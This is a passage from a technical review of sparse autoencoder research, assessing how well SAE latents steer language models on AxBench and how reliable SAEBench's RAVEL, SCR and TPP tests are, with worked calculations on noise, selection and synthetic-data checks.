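ReFT-r1 trains one unit vector $w$ per concept to recognise the concept and to produce it. For the activation $h_i$ on token $i$, the detection value is $a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$. During training, the method averages the $k$ largest detection values in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top }k} a_j\Big)\,w.$$

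If $k = 2$ and the two largest values are 6 and 4, every activation moves by $5w$. The loss is the negative log-probability that the edited model assigns to the positive answers, plus an L1 penalty on the detection values outside the top $k$. Training therefore favors a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and makes the model more likely to write about the concept. At test time, the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations, as with any other steering direction.

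ReFT-r1, difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts about equally well, with average accuracies of 0.938, 0.942 and 0.940, where 0.5 is chance, but their steering scores are 0.543, 0.239 and 0.098. Training on the effect of the edit seems to account for much of ReFT-r1's lead in steering. It isn't sufficient, because a vector trained only to make the positive answers more likely, without a detection term, scored 0.026. That vector was also the only one without a fixed length, so the missing detection term may not fully explain its low score.

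ReFT-r1 steers by adding a single direction and scores more than three times as high as adding these SAE directions, so linear steering itself is not the limit. But ReFT-r1 learns from examples much like the answers that the test rewards. Like multi-task DAS on RAVEL, it is a supervised reference point that a dictionary need not match.

### One type of dictionary

Every dictionary in the AxBench table is a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, trained on the standard objective with a penalty on the number of active latents. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether dictionaries trained on another objective would steer better. It is also unclear how much of the low score comes from the dictionaries themselves.

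Inaccurate latent descriptions may be one reason the SAEs scored poorly. If a latent makes the model write about courtrooms but its description is "formal vocabulary", the judge looks for the wrong thing and gives a low concept grade. Wu and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, saying that Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Re-picking latents with the labelled data did not help, but this method chose the latents that best recognised the concept, and the linear probe shows that a direction that recognises a concept well can still steer poorly.

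AxBench also steers with a single latent, but a wide dictionary may split a concept across several. Liu and colleagues suggest selecting those latents together. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the base model, while the test steered the instruction-tuned version.

Clamping the latent instead of adding its direction lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088. This is odd, since a latent is inactive on most tokens, where clamping it at 10 should be the same as adding 10 times its direction. The clamping formula that Wu and colleagues published may explain the drop, because it uses the latent's raw value, before the JumpReLU sets weak values to zero. For example, if an inactive latent has a raw value of −20 and the target is 10, clamping should move the activation by 10 units, but the formula moves it by 30. If the code follows the formula,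 the size of the edit varies from token to token and bears little relation to the chosen strength. This would be consistent with weak and strong clamping having similar effects on the text, which the team also found odd.

### The same calculation with and without a dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark that compares the two approaches more directly by steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. A difference-of-means direction computed from activations scored 84.5 on a measure that combines relevance with use of the right language. The same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3.

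In principle, the two directions should be close. Let $\bar{z}^{+}$ and $\bar{z}^{-}$ be the mean latent values on examples with and without the concept, $\bar{e}^{+}$ and $\bar{e}^{-}$ the mean reconstruction errors, and $v$ the ordinary difference-of-means direction. Because the decoder is linear,

$$W_{\text{dec}}(\bar{z}^{+} - \bar{z}^{-}) = v - (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-}).$$

As long as the calculation keeps every latent, the dictionary loses only the part of the difference that it fails to reconstruct. This could halve the score only if the reconstruction error were large and systematic. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two results also came from different layers (20 for the better one, 25 for the other), and that the two methods had different layers to choose from. They conclude that the activation-based pipeline scored higher, but not that the dictionary caused the lower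 score.

### Selecting latents that change the output

Latent selection has produced some of the largest reported gains in steering. Arad and colleagues start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favours when they project it onto the model's vocabulary. They run the model on the words "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and find the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

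$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

The output score is $P$ with the amplification minus $P$ without it. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the first factor in $P$ is close to 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model's next word is one the latent is supposed to promote.

A second measure, the input score, is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear among the same 20. A layer-8 latent for "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 latent for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Few latents score high on both measures. Input scores are high in the first half of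 the network and output scores are high in the last third, so a comparison of training objectives should use the same layer for every dictionary.

On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, the average steering score rose as Arad and colleagues set a higher minimum output score, with one exception.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
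| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold gain comes from comparing the paper's filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 in the original AxBench table. Against the paper's own unfiltered scores, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

The unfiltered scores are higher than the original ones partly because Arad and colleagues average in a different order. They average each grade over the five answers and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower result than AxBench's method of taking each answer's harmonic mean and then averaging. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both score 0 on AxBench, so their average is 0. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Arad and colleagues also used a different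 judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew their own sample of instructions.

It is uncertain how the filtered SAEs rank against the other methods. At layer 31, they score 0.470, above ReFT-r1's 0.401. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report reaching 90.7% of the best activation-based method's score, but they calculate this against LoRA's 0.602. Against ReFT-r1, which scored higher at 0.630, the figure is 87%. The filter also removes every concept whose latent fails the filter's test, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500 concepts. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the remaining concepts only.

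### Labelling latents from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For 11 forums, they measured how often each latent fires in each post and looked for latents whose activity matches a tag. They used Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents.

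They score each match with a version of F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms. If $\text{TP}$, $\text{FP}$ and $\text{FN}$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, the score is

$$\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + w\,\text{FP} + \text{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The researchers set $\pi_0 = 0.001$, which penalizes false alarms heavily. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have a tag, so that $w \approx 10$. One latent finds 90 of the tagged posts with 60 false alarms, and another finds 50 with 5 false alarms. The first has a higher ordinary F1 (0.72 against 0.65), but the second has a higher adjusted score (0.50 against 0.23). The researchers then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

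With these latents, average steering scores for several forums were about as high as LoRA's, which Wu and colleagues measured at 0.602 and 0.580 on this model, but still below prompting's. Random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as low as in the original study, so the improvement does not come from a more lenient judge.

The tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with them, so easier concepts explain part of the gain. They do not explain all of it, because on the concept grade alone the SAEs nearly matched prompting, which they had not done with the original descriptions. The choice of latents also mattered, since latents from the new pipeline steered better than random ones even when the researchers used Neuronpedia descriptions for both.

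The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score comes from Neuronpedia concepts, and nobody trained it on the Stack Exchange tags. If the tags helped LoRA as much as they helped prompting, LoRA would stay ahead. The pipeline also keeps only the best matches from a very large dictionary, so a researcher who needs one particular concept may not find it among them.

The layer 17 results are better evidence than the layer 32 results, because the researchers tuned their settings on layer 32. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public Llama Scope dictionaries. That experiment changed both the model and the dictionary, so either could have caused the poor steering.

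### Why the published scores are not comparable

Studies that report "AxBench scores" differ in almost every step of their procedure. The table includes *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by Wang, Hu and colleagues, which compares dictionary types.

| Study | Concepts | Edit | How the strength is chosen | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 500 Neuronpedia descriptions per layer | add the direction | 14 strengths, five answers each | GPT-4o-mini |
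| Arad and colleagues | the same, minus latents that fail the filter | raise the latent and decode without the error | 14 strengths, five answers each | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 latents from each dictionary | add the direction | 6 strengths, five answers each | GPT-4o-mini |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | up to 50 Stack Exchange tags per forum | clamp the latent and keep the error | 20 strengths, 15 answers each | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini (the paper names both) |

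Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each latent. Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one value for all latents. The difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen based each choice on three times as many answers, which makes a poor choice less likely.

They also clamped latents on every token and still got much higher scores than clamping did in the original study, so clamping itself evidently doesn't prevent good steering. Because their formula uses the latent's value after the JumpReLU, clamping works as intended on tokens where the latent is inactive.

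### Dictionary types and sparsity levels

Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries, all with the same width (about 16,000 latents) and about 500 million tokens of training. The dictionaries covered five types (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK), six L0 levels from about 50 to 820, and one middle layer in each of three models. These are good conditions for comparing sparsity mechanisms, though all five types are trained to reconstruct activations.

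The averages over all types and sparsity levels show how much selection matters. "Token confidence" is the team's own selection rule.

| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score raised the average by 71–80% in all three models, which supports the findings of Arad and colleagues on dictionaries other than Gemma Scope's. The token-confidence rule amplifies a latent on a neutral prompt and measures the change in the negative log-probability of the model's most likely next token, regardless of which words the latent promotes. If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its negative log-probability falls by $1.61 - 0.22 = 1.39$. Latents with a large change in either direction pass.

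Part of the second rule's advantage may be luck. Wang and colleagues formed several groups of highly ranked latents in each dictionary, some with only a few members, and kept the group that steered best. A group chosen this way tends to have a score above its true average.

No dictionary type was consistently best. BatchTopK had the largest and most stable gains from selection, Gated dictionaries were often near the top, and TopK gave mixed results. These gains are relative to each dictionary's own starting score, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean better steering. A type that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but steers better.

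Sampling noise makes small differences between dictionaries hard to interpret. Most answers score 0 and the rest score at least 1, so with 100 latents and five scored answers per latent, each dictionary's average has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, a large fraction of an average near 0.15. The test also uses descriptions of each dictionary's own latents, so each dictionary was scored on its own set of concepts. A dictionary type whose latents stand for simple words could score higher than one whose latents stand for abstract ideas, even if its directions were no better.

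These results fit the prediction from the training losses that the sparsity mechanism should have little effect on steering, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest effect. Selection raises the score by an average of 0.1 or more in every model, which is much easier to see than any difference between dictionary types.

### Whether a low L0 helps

Jørgensen and Hansen compared Gemma Scope dictionaries with an L0 of about 10 to less sparse ones and found little difference in steering. They contrast this with the results of Wang and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things.

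Wang and colleagues asked whether dictionaries with more interpretable latents steer better. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to predict where the latent fires. They compared dictionaries in pairs and computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the more interpretable dictionary always steers better, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if it always steers worse. Over all 90 dictionaries, $\tau$ was 0.30, so the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries and disappeared among the least sparse ones.

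| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

This table shows that interpretability is a better predictor of steering when L0 is low. It doesn't show whether steering itself is better at low L0, because dictionaries could steer equally well at every L0 and still produce this pattern. Since each value is based on 15 dictionaries, only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero.

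The study contains weak, indirect evidence that sparser dictionaries steer better. Interpretability tended to fall as L0 rose, and within four of the five dictionary types, the more interpretable dictionaries steered better. Gated dictionaries showed the opposite relationship, with a $\tau$ of −0.20. These within-type comparisons mix three models with different average scores.

The descriptions may also create some of the relation. An accurate description predicts well where a latent fires, and it also gives the judge the right concept to look for. Both scores would then rise together even if the direction the researcher adds stayed the same. After selection by token confidence, dictionaries with more interpretable latents no longer gained more than others ($\tau$ = −0.07 between interpretability and the gain).

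Jørgensen and Hansen test the effect of L0 on steering more directly, but only for the best-matching latents in very wide dictionaries. L0 does not seem to matter much when a researcher selects latents carefully. Whether it matters for latents taken at random is still open, because a less sparse dictionary could have just as many excellent latents but a worse average.

### A penalty on the dictionary's weights

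One change to the training loss did appear to double steering success. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights to a TopK dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\right).$$

The decoder directions had a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder. The researchers trained the dictionaries, which had 40 active latents per token, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small model. To steer the text, they added randomly chosen latent directions at a fixed strength, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

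The two groups are not equivalent, because the researchers sampled 300 latents from each dictionary, but with the penalty they steered only the 185 that received a valid description. If the other 115 had all failed, the success rate would be 72 in 900, or 8.0%. A difference between 6.3% and 8.0% could easily be chance. The success rate for all 300 latents would probably fall between 8.0% and the rate for the 185 alone.

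The penalty also reduced the number of working latents from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary of about that size would learn similar latents, but did not train one, so the effect may come from width rather than the objective. It may also depend on the fixed steering strength. Tuning the strength for each concept, as AxBench does, would remove any advantage that came only from a stronger effect per unit of length.

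### Nested and end-to-end dictionaries

No one appears to have published a steering comparison between nested and standard dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook trained nested dictionaries but steered only with TopK ones. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are JumpReLU SAEs trained with an additional nested loss (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports steering Gemma-3-12B with latents from this collection, added at twice their maximum activation. It does not repeat the test with standard dictionaries, so it can't show whether nesting helped. Comparing Gemma Scope 2 with the first Gemma Scope wouldn't show this either, since the two collections are for different generations of Gemma.

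The losses give little reason to expect a large direct gain from nesting, since absorption can leave a latent's decoder direction intact. Nesting could still help indirectly by making the right latent easier to find. If an "Asia" latent does not activate on posts about Japan, it will match an "Asia" tag less well, and a selection method like the one Jørgensen and Hansen used might choose a worse latent. A test could separate these effects by comparing the dictionaries twice, first with the latents the method selects and then with latents that researchers have matched by hand.

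End-to-end dictionaries have one favourable result: they beat plain and TopK SAEs in the sentiment test by Kaneko and colleagues. But steering in that test resembled end-to-end training, so the lead may not carry over to AxBench, which adds one direction to an otherwise unchanged activation and also penalises answers that lose fluency or ignore the instruction.

AxBench would not penalise end-to-end directions for the weak effect per unit of length that Lee and Heimersheim measured, because its search for the best steering strength, from 0.4 to 100 times a latent's maximum activation, could compensate. Braun and colleagues trained standard and end-to-end dictionaries under similar conditions, which would suit this comparison, but only for small models such as GPT-2, which was never trained to follow instructions. The test would need simpler prompts or new dictionaries for a model like Gemma-2-2B.

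## How far the scores can be trusted

A difference between two dictionaries' scores is evidence about their objectives only if repeating the test gives nearly the same scores and better dictionaries score higher. Chanin checked both conditions for six of SAEBench's tests, including RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin repeated each test on one fixed dictionary, tracked other dictionaries' scores during training, and ran versions of some tests on artificial data with known features.

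### Repeating a test on the same dictionary

Chanin ran every test five times on a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, which affects choices inside the test, such as how a mask or probe begins its training. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the five scores. If a researcher tests two equally good dictionaries once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With $s$ known exactly, chance would produce a difference larger than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.77s$ only 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the matching value from Student's $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

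$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The table shows this threshold for the relevant scores. Chanin gives six of the values, and the three with two decimal places follow from the same formula.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL Isolate | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
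| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 20 latents, the setting SAEBench mainly reports, the threshold for a reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so a second dictionary could score twice as high without being reliably better. SCR is much steadier. Nested dictionaries led by 30–40% on SCR, which at this dictionary's score would be a difference of at least 0.08, more than twice the SCR threshold.

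Between runs, Disentangle varies less than a tenth as much as Cause or Isolate, so Cause and Isolate must move in almost exactly opposite directions, even more so than they do across training seeds. Each run trains a new mask, and the masks seem to end up at different points on the same trade-off between changing the target attribute and preserving the others. If one dictionary scores 0.05 higher on Cause and 0.05 lower on Isolate than another in a single run, that isn't evidence that the dictionaries differ.

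The amount of noise also depends on the dictionary. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on a Llama dictionary and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. Averaging several runs helps. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to 2.27 with three runs per dictionary and to 1.46 with five. (The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.)

These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating the test. Comparisons between objectives also depend on the training seed, because each seed gives a different dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports a standard deviation of 0.009 across training seeds. With that value, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.035 for a single pair of dictionaries, about nine times the 0.004 in the table.

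### Scores during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two nested dictionaries, with 50 or 100 active latents, for 1.5 billion tokens on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and tested 28 snapshots of each. A good test should give higher scores as training improves a dictionary, but SCR and TPP often fall. When the tests used 500 latents, TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens in the four dictionaries, and SCR fell by 0.060 in the BatchTopK dictionary with 100 active latents.

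SCR with 20 latents fell by 0.065 to 0.070 per billion training tokens in the BatchTopK dictionaries but rose by 0.008 in the nested dictionary with 50 active latents. The size of nesting's advantage on SCR therefore depends on when training stops. At these rates, the gap would widen by about 0.07 between 500 million and 1.5 billion tokens.

A score could fall because the dictionary is getting worse at what the test measures, though Chanin treats the fall as a sign of a bad test. The standard objective rewards absorption, so more training could produce more of it. A drop in SCR for BatchTopK but not for nested dictionaries would then reflect a real difference between them. This explanation fits the results with 500 latents less well, because the nested dictionaries' scores fell there too.

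On RAVEL, Cause and Isolate stayed nearly flat for both types of dictionary, so the steady rise in Disentangle must be small. It is visible only because the noise in the other two scores cancels out. Chanin also compared the spread between the four dictionaries' average scores with the random variation between snapshots of the same dictionary. The ratio was 14 for plain reconstruction error, 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with 20 or fewer latents, 2.6 for Disentangle, 1.0 for Cause and 0.7 for Isolate. Choosing the better of two dictionaries by Cause at a single snapshot is therefore close to chance, even when one is nested and the other is not.

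### Telling similar nested dictionaries apart

Researchers usually compare dictionaries that differ much less than these. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of a nested dictionary, each with three seeds and 300 million tokens. The variants drew one, two, three and four random cut-offs respectively at every training step. The audit then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes from one snapshot to the next.

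| Score | Between variants | Between seeds | Between snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Isolate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Cause | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Disentangle was the only score from these three tests with a share between variants above 0.20, a level that pure noise reached in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulations. Chanin concludes that it carries a small but real signal. But the simulations treated every snapshot as independent, and the nine snapshots from one training run share that run's random variation. Even if the variants were identical, their averages over three seeds would differ, with a variance about a third of the variance between seeds, or 0.09 on the table's scale. The observed variance is 0.25, nearly three times that. With four variants and three seeds, chance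 alone would produce such a ratio about one time in ten. The variant with the best Disentangle score also differed between seeds, so the signal is plausible but not established.

A different variant scored best with each seed on Cause, SCR with 10 latents, and TPP with 10 or 20 latents. If the best variant were chosen at random for each seed, all the choices would differ 38% of the time, so noise alone could explain this. But a researcher who trained each variant only once would have seen a clear winner on each of these scores.

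When Chanin ranked dictionaries by each SAEBench score that was not mostly noise, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and nested dictionaries, but only 0.08 for the four nested variants. SAEBench can therefore detect a large change in the training objective, but usually not a small one.

### Artificial data with known features

A test can give stable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Checking this requires data whose true features are known, and *SynthSAEBench* by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provides it. It generates each artificial activation as follows:

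1. Every feature has a fixed random direction. Some features are common and most are rare.
2. The generator decides which features are present, about 34 at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 sit in 128 trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other. "Asia" could be a parent, with "Japan" and "Vietnam" as two of its four children.
3. Each feature that is present gets a random strength, which is scaled by the strength of its parent.
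4. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

A dictionary sees only the sums. Its 4,096 latents are deliberately too few, because real dictionaries are probably too narrow as well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure a sparse dictionary's quality in two ways. F1 measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the decoder directions are right. It is the highest average cosine similarity that can be reached by pairing latents with features one to one. Suppose latent 1 has a similarity of 0.7 with feature A and 0.6 with feature B, and latent 2 has 0.6 with A and 0.1 with B. Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives an average of 0.4. The other pairing gives 0.6, so the MCC is 0.6.

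Nested dictionaries led on both F1 and MCC, with five training seeds at each L0. They did worse at the lowest L0 values because many of their latents stopped firing. They still led when the data varied in how often features occur, how strongly they correlate and how deep the trees go. But when each feature's strength varied widely, standard dictionaries with an L1 penalty had the best MCC.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking on the same artificial data. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between learned directions and true features was 0.31 for nested dictionaries, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. This measure is looser than MCC because it doesn't pair directions and features one to one, so it should give higher values. Yet most of these scores are far below the 0.56 to 0.79 that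 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's trained dictionaries reached on MCC. Differences in training therefore seem a likelier cause of the conflict than the objectives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted their training for this data and added a term that revives silent latents separately at each cut-off of a nested dictionary. Their result is the stronger of the two because they repeated it with different seeds, but the conflict shows that the advantage of nested dictionaries depends on good training.

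Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no hierarchy or correlation. When some features were much more common than others, nested, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries found only 7–9% of the features, while TopK found 43%. Nesting should not help on this data, since it is meant to reduce absorption, which requires one feature to imply another.

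### SCR and TPP against the known features

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the SynthSAEBench data, covering five types at seven levels of L0. The artificial version of TPP uses groups of four sibling features and checks whether zeroing the latents for one sibling leaves the probes for the other three unaffected. The artificial version of SCR takes the wanted and unwanted features from different trees so that they can occur together. RAVEL has no artificial version because it needs a language model that answers questions.

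The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A good test would have a correlation near 1.

| Test | 10 latents zeroed | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, the 4,096 most common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rarer features | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

The rarer features serve as a control, because a dictionary with 4,096 latents probably has none dedicated to them. TPP should therefore not track quality on these features, but it tracks quality better on them than on the common ones.

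Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions and true strengths of the 4,096 most common features. On SCR with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. The fixed number of zeroed latents could explain this. If one latent carries the whole unwanted feature, zeroing it removes the feature, and zeroing the other nine can only remove information that the classifier needs. A worse dictionary spreads the unwanted feature over several latents, so zeroing more of the ten helps. Zeroing 500 latents would hurt a good dictionary's score much more, which fits the negative correlation.

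Neither TPP nor SCR has a setting that clearly passes both this check and the one on training. With 10 latents, the TPP score rises during training but is unrelated to true quality. With 500 latents, it tracks quality but falls during training. The SCR score with 10 latents also tracks quality, but it falls as BatchTopK dictionaries train. Chanin recommends against using either test.

There is more reason to trust SCR with few latents than that advice implies. Its correlation with true quality stayed positive up to 20 latents, the setting most published comparisons use, and nested dictionaries lead on both SCR and the true features. But the correlation is fragile. In one sweep, it fell from 0.79 to 0.54 when Chanin trained the probes on batches of 64 examples instead of 16. On three variants of the artificial data, it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each value comes from only five trained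 dictionaries, so some of that range is probably chance.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Another way to check a test is to give it a dictionary that should fail. Chanin took a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. Disentangle fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR with 10 latents fell from 0.208 to −0.002. A dictionary with random weights and the same L0 scored almost the same as the shuffled one. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but its standard deviation on the intact dictionary was 0.029, so even this drop was not much larger than the noise.

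This check is easy for RAVEL to pass because RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error. A dictionary that can't reconstruct activations ruins the model's answers whatever its latents mean, so the broken dictionaries scored well below 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues made the check harder by training dictionaries to reconstruct activations while keeping part of each dictionary random. They trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160. The table gives Disentangle scores on SAEBench's version of RAVEL, with the standard deviation over three seeds, and the share of activation variance that the BatchTopK dictionaries explained.

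| Dictionary | Variance explained | Disentangle, BatchTopK | Disentangle, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.722 ± 0.046 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.739 ± 0.038 |
| Random decoder, never trained | 0.43 | 0.562 ± 0.027 | 0.591 ± 0.027 |
| Random encoder, never trained | 0.48 | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.623 ± 0.024 |

The paper concludes that causal editing can't distinguish learned features from random ones. Only the second row supports this. With a truly random decoder, the score drops most of the way to 0.5, so learned directions do raise the score. The paper's own significance tests, which also cover another layer and another model, favour full training in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL.

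Nor are the directions in the second row really random. Training could move each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Let $r$ be the random start and $f$ a true feature at right angles to it. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature. This rules out learning the feature exactly, but not learning most of the way towards it. Tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 still allow similarities of 0.44 and 0.31, and the Disentangle score fell to 0.712 and 0.681.

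The comparison is also imprecise. The first two BatchTopK scores differ by 0.008, but with three seeds and standard deviations this large, the margin of error is about 0.10 either way. Full training could be better by 0.09, and this experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

The random encoder's result is more troubling. Although this encoder is untrained, its score is about two thirds of the way from that of an edit that changes nothing to that of a fully trained dictionary. This is probably because of how the test selects latents. Even random latents respond differently to Paris and Tokyo, their decoder directions are trained, and the supervised mask can choose from 74,000 of them using thousands of labelled examples. Much of a dictionary's Disentangle score may therefore come from the mask, which is the same for every objective and so makes objectives look more alike.

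The results for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B are less informative. The fully trained dictionaries scored 0.51 to 0.53 there and the constrained ones 0.48 to 0.52, so none of them separated the attributes. At layer 19, every dictionary with an untrained part scored between 0.491 and 0.494, which suggests that a swap with no effect scores about 0.49 in SAEBench's version of RAVEL, and that shared attribute values hardly raise this floor.

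There seems to be no direct reply to this experiment, though Chanin's shuffled dictionaries come closest. The two sets of results are compatible. RAVEL scores fall sharply when reconstruction is bad and clearly when directions are random, but they may not fall when directions are only partly right.

Korznikov and colleagues also observed that a JumpReLU dictionary had nearly finished improving its reconstruction after 10% of training, when most of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when dictionaries are trained with little computation, reconstruction can look finished while directions from different seeds are barely more alike than those of random dictionaries. Directions may also have been far from settled in the five-seed comparison that found no benefit from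 nesting at an L0 of 400. It used a different training method from *Sanity Checks*, but trained on only 50 million tokens, 10% of the number used there.

Some researchers randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that dictionary latents were about as interpretable for a model with random weights as for a trained one. SAEBench's control showed the same weakness in TPP. RAVEL avoids this problem because a model with random weights can't reliably output the country that Paris is in.

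### The judge and the concepts in AxBench

Chanin left AxBench out of the audit because it tests steering methods in general, not dictionaries specifically. The main evidence about its judge, GPT-4o-mini, comes from Wu and colleagues themselves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that they had five people each grade 30 steered answers from Gemma-2-9B, produced by six methods. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the human graders, and 0.57 among the humans.

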